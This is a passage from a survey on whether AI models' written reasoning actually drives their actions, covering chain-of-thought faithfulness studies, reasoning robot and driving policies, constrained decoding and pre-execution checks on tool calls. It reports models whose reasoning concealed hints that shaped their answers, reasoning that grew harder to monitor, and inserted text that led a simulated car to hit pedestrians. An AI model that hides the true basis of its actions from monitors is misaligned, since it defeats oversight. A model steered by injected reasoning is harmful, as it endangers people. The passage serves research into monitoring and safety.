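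In half of the 1,276 decisions, the agent's preferred move stopped changing by the time 49 percent of the text was written. When the text explicitly stated a choice of move, the agent's preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

A model's settled preference for a move can still change if its written reasoning changes. Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move that the reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much text they transplanted, while the move originally made on that map had 0.13 to 0.17. The probability of the reasoning's move is surprisingly high for the shortest transplants, which contained only the first tenth of the reasoning. In ordinary runs, the eventual move had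 an average probability of only 0.35 over that stretch, so the pairs may have contained unusually clear decisions.

Adding a single sentence could change which move the model favoured. The researchers added one that said the second-favourite move was correct. That move became the favourite every time the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in 9.6 percent of cases.

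These are large effects, but the model had to choose right after the inserted text and could not reconsider. The sentence also named the move. The test shows that text can redirect the choice, but not that the model normally reaches its choice through the steps of its argument.

Changing the model's internal computation had less effect. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from a set of hidden states covering at most the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move to these states produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing the whole set with hidden states from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8 percent of the time.

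The model can process text only through its hidden states, so this comparison doesn't show that the text controls the action and the hidden states don't. A transplanted passage changes everything the model computes from it, whereas these edits changed the hidden states of a few tokens at one layer. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tested gave them little control, even though the hidden states contained relevant information.

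An agent may also fail to use information that it can report. In three cases, the grid-world model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. Qwen3-8B could report a file's lock status almost perfectly if nothing had changed since the last explicit message about it. But when it acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 log-file violations involved files that such a message had listed as locked.

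### A poker rule that the model writes and overrides

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used games of Texas Hold'em poker to study the link from a model's reasoning to its stated decision separately from the link from that decision to its action. The models almost always acted on the decision they stated. They wrote it on a labelled line, and the action contradicted it in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder method, which searched the text for phrases such as "should raise", gave rates of 26 percent for Haiku and 22 percent for Gemini, but most of these apparent contradictions came from moves that the model had mentioned but not chosen.

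The first link was weaker. In one hand, Haiku estimated that it had a 42 percent chance of winning and needed a 16.7 percent chance to break even. It wrote that it should raise whenever the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 points, but then decided to call, a more cautious move that only matches the current bet. It added that the hand was of marginal strength, which the rule doesn't consider. This remark appears after the decision in the log, so writing it can't have caused the decision.

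Of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify, 218 were misapplied rules like this one. All but one of the 218 were too cautious, whereas arithmetic slips should produce errors in both directions. When the prompt included an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. Like the language model in the braking example, Haiku wrote a rule and sometimes acted on something else. Wang didn't edit the rule, so even the decisions that matched it could have had other causes.

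### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Researchers began testing whether written reasoning explains a model's answers before most of this work on agents. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biased examples in the prompt. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their written reasoning gave other explanations without mentioning the bias.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording did little harm, so the benefit of reasoning didn't seem to come from extra processing time or from a code hidden in the wording. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets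 of science questions.

In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported experiments that added hints to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. These rates are low, but the questions didn't require written reasoning.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed up on this point. It noted that a model can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A, without writing anything about it. METR's researchers therefore wrote clues that take some work to decipher, such as an email thread with a brainteaser whose solution, plus 4, gave the answer. They examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, and found only three in which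 the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is more lenient than requiring the model to acknowledge the hint. METR also used an unnatural prompt that pushed models to use the clues, which might have made them more open about using them. Even so, the result suggests that the low rates in the earlier experiments don't apply to information that a model has to work through in writing.

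Other work questioned what an unmentioned hint shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint towards A might lead the model to assess A more favourably. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets Turpin and colleagues as ruling out a simple chain from question to reasoning to answer. That interpretation holds only if the reasoning stays much the same with and without the bias.

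Simple hints have also become less useful for testing. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings.

### Changing one step at a time

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether single steps of free-form reasoning have a causal effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

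| Model | Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy before the edit | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| | Error led to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy before the edit | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| | Error led to a wrong answer | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Accuracy before the edit | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
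| | Error led to a wrong answer | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

In all three models, errors spread more often on tasks where the model was less accurate. They spread much less overall in the DeepSeek model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on every benchmark.

The Gemma gradient is probably real but less steep than the table shows. On BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that the automatic labels overcounted the errors that had spread. In a random sample, the annotators' rates for the three benchmarks were 0, 15 and 24 percent. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the automatic rates ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

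Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 percent of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8 percent to the kind of error. But the kind of error can evidently matter a lot on a particular task. On multi-step arithmetic, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, while a misleading sentence did so 18.6 percent of the time.

They also call the reasoning decorative when the model ignores an inserted error, which goes too far. If Gemma reads a false 7 in its reasoning, finds 3 in the question and continues with 3, it has bypassed one bad step, but it may still depend on the correct steps before the error and those it writes afterwards.

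*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses chains of two to six lookups with invented names. For example, a prompt might say that Dorvin's teacher is Melka and Melka's neighbour is Tarsu, then ask for the neighbour of Dorvin's teacher. The model writes "Melka" as its first step and then answers "Tarsu". In a second run, the researchers change the first fact so that the teacher is Pilbo, whose neighbour is Ransk. They copy the model's internal activations from the word "Pilbo" to the place where it wrote "Melka" in the first run. If the model uses this step, its answer should change to "Ransk".

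Inserting activations into Qwen3-4B changed its answer to the predicted name in 76.9 percent of 851 interventions, compared with 11.3 percent when the activations went in a random place. Changing the written name instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of 873 cases. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 54.8 percent for activations and 67.6 percent for text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a step matters, but the activation test may instead understate it. That test changes one layer and leaves the original word in the prompt, so the model may still recover the original name through other layers. Even changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83 percent of the time. Changing the text is the more direct test of whether a model's answer depends on the text it wrote.

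### Does reasoning matter most on hard tasks?

Several of these studies suggest that written reasoning matters most when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. Lanham and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea. They compared answers with and without reasoning, and on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning mattered less when the sums were easier.

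*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examined this result and its measure. A model that answers a question correctly with or without reasoning gives the same answer both times, so the measure can fall simply because accuracy has risen. The measure also rests on the assumption that how much a model relies on its reasoning is a proxy for faithfulness.

Hint experiments support the proposal. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when the hint required computation, they did this at a rate only slightly above baseline. METR's results also support the proposal.

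The lookup experiment fits the proposal less well. As the chains grew from two steps to six, Qwen3-4B's dependence on its steps barely changed in the activation test, staying between 75 and 79 percent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68 to 30 percent, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which assesses individual pieces of reasoning, also found more unfaithful reasoning on harder problems. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleting a step changed Kimi-K2.5's answers far more often when the model sorted news articles by topic than when it did mathematics.

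Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". METR measured whether a model could decipher a clue without writing, while Jia and Mu measured accuracy when the model did write. A school mathematics problem can be easy with written steps and nearly impossible without them, so Gemma's high accuracy on GSM8K doesn't show that its reasoning was unnecessary. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane varied the number of steps, but these small models may need to write down even a two-step lookup.

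A narrower version of the proposal is more convincing. If a model can't do a task without writing, a correct answer must depend on something it wrote, unless it was a lucky guess. This is true almost by definition, but the text may still be incomplete or hard for a reader to understand.

Written reasoning can also affect what a model does on tasks that it could do without reasoning. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' model only from 42 to 43 percent, but often changed which answer it gave. In the file-lock task, reasoning almost eliminated violations at files whose locks had never changed, although the model could report those locks without any reasoning. Wrong reasoning may therefore do harm even when the task is easy.

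### Why a causal effect is not a complete path

As in the braking example, even if editing the reasoning changes the action, the prompt may also affect the action without passing through the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning "necessary" if changing it changes the answer, and notes that necessary reasoning can still leave out important information from the prompt.

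The file-lock experiment tested directly for a bypass by changing the history while holding the reasoning fixed. The change almost never affected whether the agent moved the file, but it did shift the probability of the move. The experiment also covered only one fact, so an agent that followed its reasoning about locks in every test could still be more willing to move a file after a user calls the job urgent.

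The urgent message could also influence the reasoning without appearing in it, perhaps by making the agent less likely to write that it should check the lock first. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence such choices while the text remains plausible. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. An experimenter who edited the reasoning would find that it controls the action, but still couldn't tell from reading it why the agent wrote it.

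Training can change how strongly written reasoning affects the action and how much the text reveals, but it can't create a bypass in an enforced structure. The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's study followed inserted errors less often than the other two models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned cues in the prompt more often than other models, though the difference varied a lot between types of cue. But such training doesn't reliably make single steps matter to the answer. In the step-deletion experiments, the reasoning version of Grok-4 seldom changed its answers, unlike o4-mini.

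Most of the interventions on reasoning in this section used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates they found may not apply to the strongest current agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

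## Robot policies that write reasoning before they move

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and outputs motor commands. Engineers traditionally divided this work among separate modules for recognising objects, planning a path and controlling the motors, and specified what each module passed to the next. A VLA replaces most of these modules with a single network built around a language model that can process images. Some VLAs also write a few sentences before they move, naming the objects in view and the next subtask. A person can read this text and, in some systems, edit it.

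*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes such a policy for a robot arm. After writing its reasoning, the policy outputs ten steps of movement at once, each with three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It then takes new images and reasons again. The images and the instruction stay in its context while it computes the movements, so they can affect the movements directly.

### The chain from image to trajectory

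Foutter and colleagues study driving, where the action is a trajectory of 24 waypoints over the next six seconds. Before the trajectory, their planner writes three things:

1. Scene (z₁): the road, the signals and other road users.
2. Justification (z₂): why this scene and the car's goal call for a certain manoeuvre.
3. Decision (z₃): one label for speed, such as "yield", and one for steering, such as "lane keeping".

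With these steps written out, the earlier formula for a reasoning policy (o is the observation and a the action) becomes

p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁, o) × p(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) × p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

The ideal chain becomes

p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Every stage of the ordinary policy can use the image, but in the chain only the scene description can, and each later stage depends only on the one before it. So if the description leaves out a cyclist, the cyclist can't affect the trajectory.

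A policy is mechanistically faithful if its reasoning mediates its action. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in its reasoning, the car must turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original action by another route. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the steps agree. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for agreement: image and scene, scene and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory.

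Papers use these terms differently. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "behavioural faithfulness" to describe whether reasoning reflects the process behind an answer, which is closer to the mechanistic sense used here.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues consider mechanistic faithfulness impractical to train for directly, so they rewarded agreement instead. To build a critic, called Pinocchio, they first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label the five pairs in 40,000 examples, some with inserted contradictions, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels. In a sample of 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

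They then trained the planner by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. They rewarded accurate trajectories, reasoning that Pinocchio classed as consistent, and correct formatting. The table compares the planner's results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany with those of planners that started from the same model. Trajectory error is the average distance from the human driver's path, so lower is better.

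| Training | Trajectory error | Decision matches trajectory | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent reasoning, with slightly lower accuracy. But Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and graded the final planners, so the planner may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. The experiment compared predicted paths with recorded ones. The planners never controlled a car, even in simulation, so the results can't show whether the planner would have had fewer collisions.

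To test robustness, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 images. The Pinocchio planner responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its trajectory 7.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement. But if each model gave one response per image, these percentages correspond to five images and three, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

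The Pinocchio planner's trajectory, scored separately, responded appropriately to 31.8 percent of the hazards, and in about three-quarters of those cases the reasoning contained no matching response. Some of these trajectories may have been right by luck, but we would also expect this result if the image affected the trajectory directly.

None of these evaluations edited the written reasoning. The hazard test changed the image, which can affect the trajectory whether or not the reasoning does. Foutter and colleagues swapped reasoning between examples while training one comparison planner, but they evaluated that planner for agreement, like the others. The results therefore show that training can make reasoning and action agree more often, but not that the reasoning came to determine the action.

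### Editing what driving models write

Other researchers have intervened on the reasoning itself, and the results differ sharply between models.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write reasoning and then plan the next few seconds of driving. It scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulation. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it scored 92.2. A version trained without reasoning scored 92.6, and one trained without reasoning or images scored 92.5.

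The model could do without both because its prompt also stated the car's speed, recent path and route. Continuing the recent motion is usually good enough over three seconds. A model trained without this information scored only 79.2. In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but the written reasoning still correctly supported the original manoeuvre in every sample they inspected.

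Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that how often a model's reasoning matches its actions can be a poor guide to whether the reasoning causes them. They compared several driving models in a simulator, and ORION's reasoning matched its actions most often. They then took a passage that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The passage shortened the predicted path over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres, but this effect did not come from its meaning, since the same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

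Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning matched its actions less often, partly because the model kept writing that the car should brake even when the car had almost stopped. The meaning of the reasoning still affected the driving. On an empty road, inserting reasoning about a car ahead shortened the distance travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres.

This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking its lane, so a conspicuous enough obstacle in the image could override the text. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. The text may have less effect in normal use, because the simulator's images look unlike Alpamayo's training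 images, which probably weakened the influence of vision.

Training may explain some of the difference between models. Alpamayo R1 responded three to five times less strongly to inserted text than the later version 1.5. The developers of version 1.5 used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between reasoning and action, but they also used a better base model and more data. Reinforcement learning didn't repair the link in Song and colleagues' model, but they rewarded accurate plans and the right format, not agreement between the plan and the reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which tests whether driving models can answer causal questions about a scene, also found that rewards matter. Training for driving lowered scores by 2 to 34 percentage points, and the mix of rewards explained the range better than model size or architecture did.

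If Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its reasoning, correcting the reasoning should improve its driving. Karnik, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), using a separate model that predicts from the images and the text so far whether the finished reasoning will be correct. When correct reasoning seems unlikely, the software favours words that improve the prediction. This raised the share of reasoning that Claude Opus 5 judged correct from 75.9 to 90.0 percent. On the 300 simulated drives where the uncorrected model strayed furthest from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. Across all 888 drives, the change was small and not statistically significant.

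The corrected reasoning also contained more than twice as many statements about braking on the 300 difficult drives, where the uncorrected model tended to go too fast. Some of the benefit may come from driving more slowly in general. As a control, researchers could insert the same number of braking statements at arbitrary moments and count the collisions.

### Conflicting results from one robot arm

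Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA. This raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69 to 90 percent, but its success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 percent. When the uncorrected reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 15 percent of the time, and didn't move noticeably in the remaining cases. The lack of movement isn't necessarily a failure, since the arm may still have been approaching the object, but that is a less plausible explanation for the opposite movements.

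The researchers then replaced the reasoning in 100 runs. The policy succeeded in 86 percent of runs with its own reasoning, 89 percent with correct reasoning, 90 percent with gibberish and 91 percent with none. It also succeeded in 91 percent when the intended action was reversed, for example from "grasp" to "release". These differences could all be due to chance. The edits changed the gripper commands in 19 to 27 percent of cases, so the text had some effect, but the effect didn't follow from its meaning.

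Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the same policy can depend heavily on its reasoning. They used ten tasks that all take place in one scene, and changed the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names changed | 76.5% |
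| Object names changed | Written from the changed instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names changed | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the wrong instruction in the prompt, correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. The rate was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have affected the movements directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted the policy. The method of inserting the reasoning may also have contributed.

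The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the disagreement. When ten tasks share a scene, the policy can't tell from the image which one the user wants, so it has to get the goal from text. In three other sets of tasks, where language matters less for identifying the goal, changing the names in the reasoning reduced performance by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues also left the correct instruction in the prompt, so the policy could find the goal without its reasoning. With 100 runs, they could have missed an effect of several points.

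Both results would make sense if DeepThinkVLA sometimes uses its reasoning to identify the right object but relies on the images to decide when to close the gripper. Other policies may use their reasoning differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment with a policy called GraspVLA, in which researchers paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning 94 percent of the time and never completed the task in the instruction.

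### The cost of closing the direct path

Designers could guarantee that the reasoning mediates the action by giving the movement stage only the text. The text would then have to contain every visual detail needed for the movement.

In the strict chain that Foutter and colleagues describe, only the decision reaches the final stage. Their labels allow 96 combinations, from 8 options for speed and 12 for steering, while a trajectory consists of 72 numbers. All scenes labelled "yield" and "lane keeping" would lead to the same range of trajectories, whether the pedestrian was 5 metres away or 30 and whether the road curved left or right. The problem is even harder for a robot arm, which may need the angle of a mug's handle and its position to within a few millimetres, both of which change relative to the gripper as the arm moves.

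A model could write out coordinates, but it would have to estimate them accurately and update them constantly. The text would also be harder for people to check, which defeats much of its purpose.

Closing the direct path would also remove a safeguard. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the blocked lane even though it had written that the road was clear. Without a direct path, it would have had to act on the false text alone.

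A bottleneck can also consist of learned vectors instead of words. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy in which only 64 such vectors pass from the language model to the stage that computes movements. They can carry fine visual detail, and the movement stage gets image information only through them. But the vectors have no labels, so a person can't read them or correct a mistaken object name.

*TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model to produce reasoning, but the model's movement stage can't read it. On the tasks tested, this policy did as well as one whose movement stage could. Learning to reason can therefore improve a robot's performance even when correcting the written reasoning would not change how the robot moves.

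A less drastic option is to keep the direct path from image to action and check the result. *Do What You Say* (2025) keeps the written plan fixed and selects, from several candidate actions, those whose predicted outcome follows the plan. The image can still supply the detail that precise movement needs, while the plan rules out some actions. The check is limited by how well the software predicts and judges outcomes, and by what the plan mentions. If the plan is to put a cup on the shelf, an action that knocks over a glass on the way might still pass.

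## Tool schemas and rules checked when a tool is called

An agent's tool calls are easier to check in advance than a robot's movements, whose effects software can only estimate. Each call is a short piece of structured text that ordinary software receives before the tool runs. A tool schema specifies the tool's name, its fields and their types, and each call must match it. The schema for a payment tool might require a text recipient and a numeric amount.

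People often confuse three ways of controlling such calls:

- Schema in the prompt: the developer describes the format and asks the model to follow it. The model can still write anything.
- Schema enforced during generation: constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the format.
- Rule checked before execution: after the model has written the call, separate software tests it against a rule, such as a limit on the amount, and decides whether to run it.

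A schema in the prompt is only context, like the plan in SWE-agent's prompt. Constrained decoding limits how the model can write a call, and a rule checked before execution can stop the call from running.

### How constrained decoding works

Developers usually write tool schemas for JSON, a standard text format for named fields and their values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how Outlines, a software library, turns a JSON schema into a finite state machine. This is a table of the possible positions in the output and the tokens that may follow each one. The model then writes its call as follows:

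1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The state machine, which has tracked the output so far, identifies the tokens that could still lead to a valid call.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, the state machine moves to the next position, and the process repeats.

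If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

P(token) / Z

Suppose the user wants to pay $100, and the model has just written the field name "amount". The model assigns a probability of 45 percent to the digit 1, 5 percent to the digit 2, 40 percent to a quotation mark and 10 percent to a dollar sign. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark and the dollar sign. Z, the total probability of the remaining options, is 0.5, so dividing by Z doubles the probabilities of the two digits to 90 and 10 percent.

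The wrong digit's probability rose by the same proportion as the right one's. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished call, but it uses no information about which amount the user wants. The guarantee doesn't cover a call that is cut off because the model reaches its length limit.

### Whether constraints make answers worse

Several papers had reported that models reason less accurately when software forces their output into a format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this loss came from changes to the prompt and output format, not from blocking tokens.

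They support this with a short proof. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and has a probability P of giving the correct answer. With constrained decoding, this probability becomes

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the result can't be lower than P. For example, if the model has a 60 percent chance of being right and the software removes 20 percent of the probability at one step, the chance rises to 75 percent.

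The proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, which is false if the schema accepts only whole numbers and the answer is 2.5. It also assumes that the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the benefit is that software can read more of the answers.

Constraints on the reasoning itself are riskier. Accuracy falls to zero if they exclude every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and it could rise or fall if they exclude some good reasoning and some bad.

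In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of several names. Each model reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer, either with or without constraints. The constraints raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Because the constraints covered both the answer's format and what a valid answer looks like, this result doesn't separate the two effects.

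Changing the format made a much bigger difference, in both directions. When the models had to put their reasoning and answer in constrained JSON, Qwen3.5-2B scored 69.1 percent, up from 22.4 percent for a plain-text baseline, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 77 percent, down from 85.9. This supports the argument that blocking tokens isn't the main problem. But a developer who adopts a schema normally changes the prompt and the format too, so accuracy may still fall even if blocking tokens isn't the main cause.

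Other evidence is mixed. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* cites work on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in which constraints made outputs valid but lowered accuracy in mathematics and slowed the models down. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) reports that a Gemma model scored 73 percent on a JSON task without constraints and between 73 and 80 percent with them, depending on the software library. The libraries' results may differ partly because the JSON Schema standard doesn't define where spaces and line breaks go, and models are sensitive to them. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) therefore treats the model, prompt, schema and decoding software as one system, and records whether an output parses separately from whether its answer is correct.

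The gap between valid and correct output is large even for strong models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. The benchmark also compared a schema in the prompt with the same schema enforced by the model's provider, using three models and 115 items drawn from audio:

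| Model | Valid JSON: prompt only | Valid JSON: enforced | Correct values: prompt only | Correct values: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

For the Gemini models, enforcement made the output valid more often but barely changed how much of it was true. GPT-5.4 produced valid output for about 7 fewer of the 115 items with enforcement. Full enforcement should have made every model's output 100 percent valid, so perhaps the providers enforce only part of a schema, or some outputs stopped before they were complete. A developer who relies on a provider's "structured output" setting should therefore check each call when it arrives.

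### One payment through three layers

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other people with that name. Suppose the contact list includes a colleague called Bob and the user's daughter, and the payment software has two rules. One blocks payments above $500, and the other asks the user to confirm payments to anyone outside the family.

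With only a schema in the prompt, the model could write any of the calls below. The table shows what happens to each of them once software enforces the schema and the rules:

| Call | Enforced schema | $500 limit | Family rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a hundred dollars" to the son | Prevents it | Not reached | Not reached |
| $10,000 to the son | Allows it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| $100 to the colleague | Allows it | Allows it | Asks the user |
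| $100 to the daughter | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| $100 to the son | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

A payment to the wrong Bob is still valid JSON. The developer could tighten the schema to accept only the user's contacts as recipients, which would prevent the model from inventing an account number, but both Bobs are contacts. The limit prevents an overpayment but doesn't affect who gets the money. The family rule catches a mistaken payment to the colleague but not one to the daughter.

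The right recipient depends on what the user meant, and the tool call doesn't contain that information. A rule can check the call against a list, a number or a record. To check it against the user's intention, the software has to ask the user, and the user has to read the question before agreeing.

A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. If one spends $45,000 and the other spends $60,000 at the same time, without seeing each other's spending, each payment fits within the budget but the total is $105,000.

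In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and a single component that sees the whole budget decides on each proposal. If it approves the $45,000 payment first, only $55,000 remains, so it rejects the other payment. Sterling proves that agents in this design can't break a declared rule, whatever they propose. But if the designer wrote the wrong rule, the system will enforce it just as reliably.

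All these checks also require that the software run exactly the call it checked and that the agent have no other way to make a payment.

### Shielding: ruling out actions that lead to trouble later

Some actions are harmless at the time but make harm unavoidable later. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before it reaches the edge, so a rule that applies only at the edge comes too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a method that plans ahead for such cases.

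A shield is a program that restricts or corrects the actions of a learning agent. Designers compute it in advance from two ingredients:

- A safety specification states what must never happen. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time.
- An abstract model describes the environment in simplified form, with finitely many states. It can leave out detail but must allow for everything relevant to safety that the real environment might do.

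An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it ever violates the specification. The algorithm finds the "winning region", the set of all states from which the agent can stay safe forever, however the environment behaves within the model. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the agent inside this region.

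A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or let the agent choose and replace any forbidden action with a permitted one.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank, which must always contain more than 0 and less than 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

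Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again. A level of 99 litres is safe but 100 is not, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. Between these limits, the agent is free to learn which water levels use the least energy.

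Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can violate the specification only after the environment does something the model rules out. Like the proofs about learned controllers, this guarantee holds only if the model, the sensor readings and the specification are all correct. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

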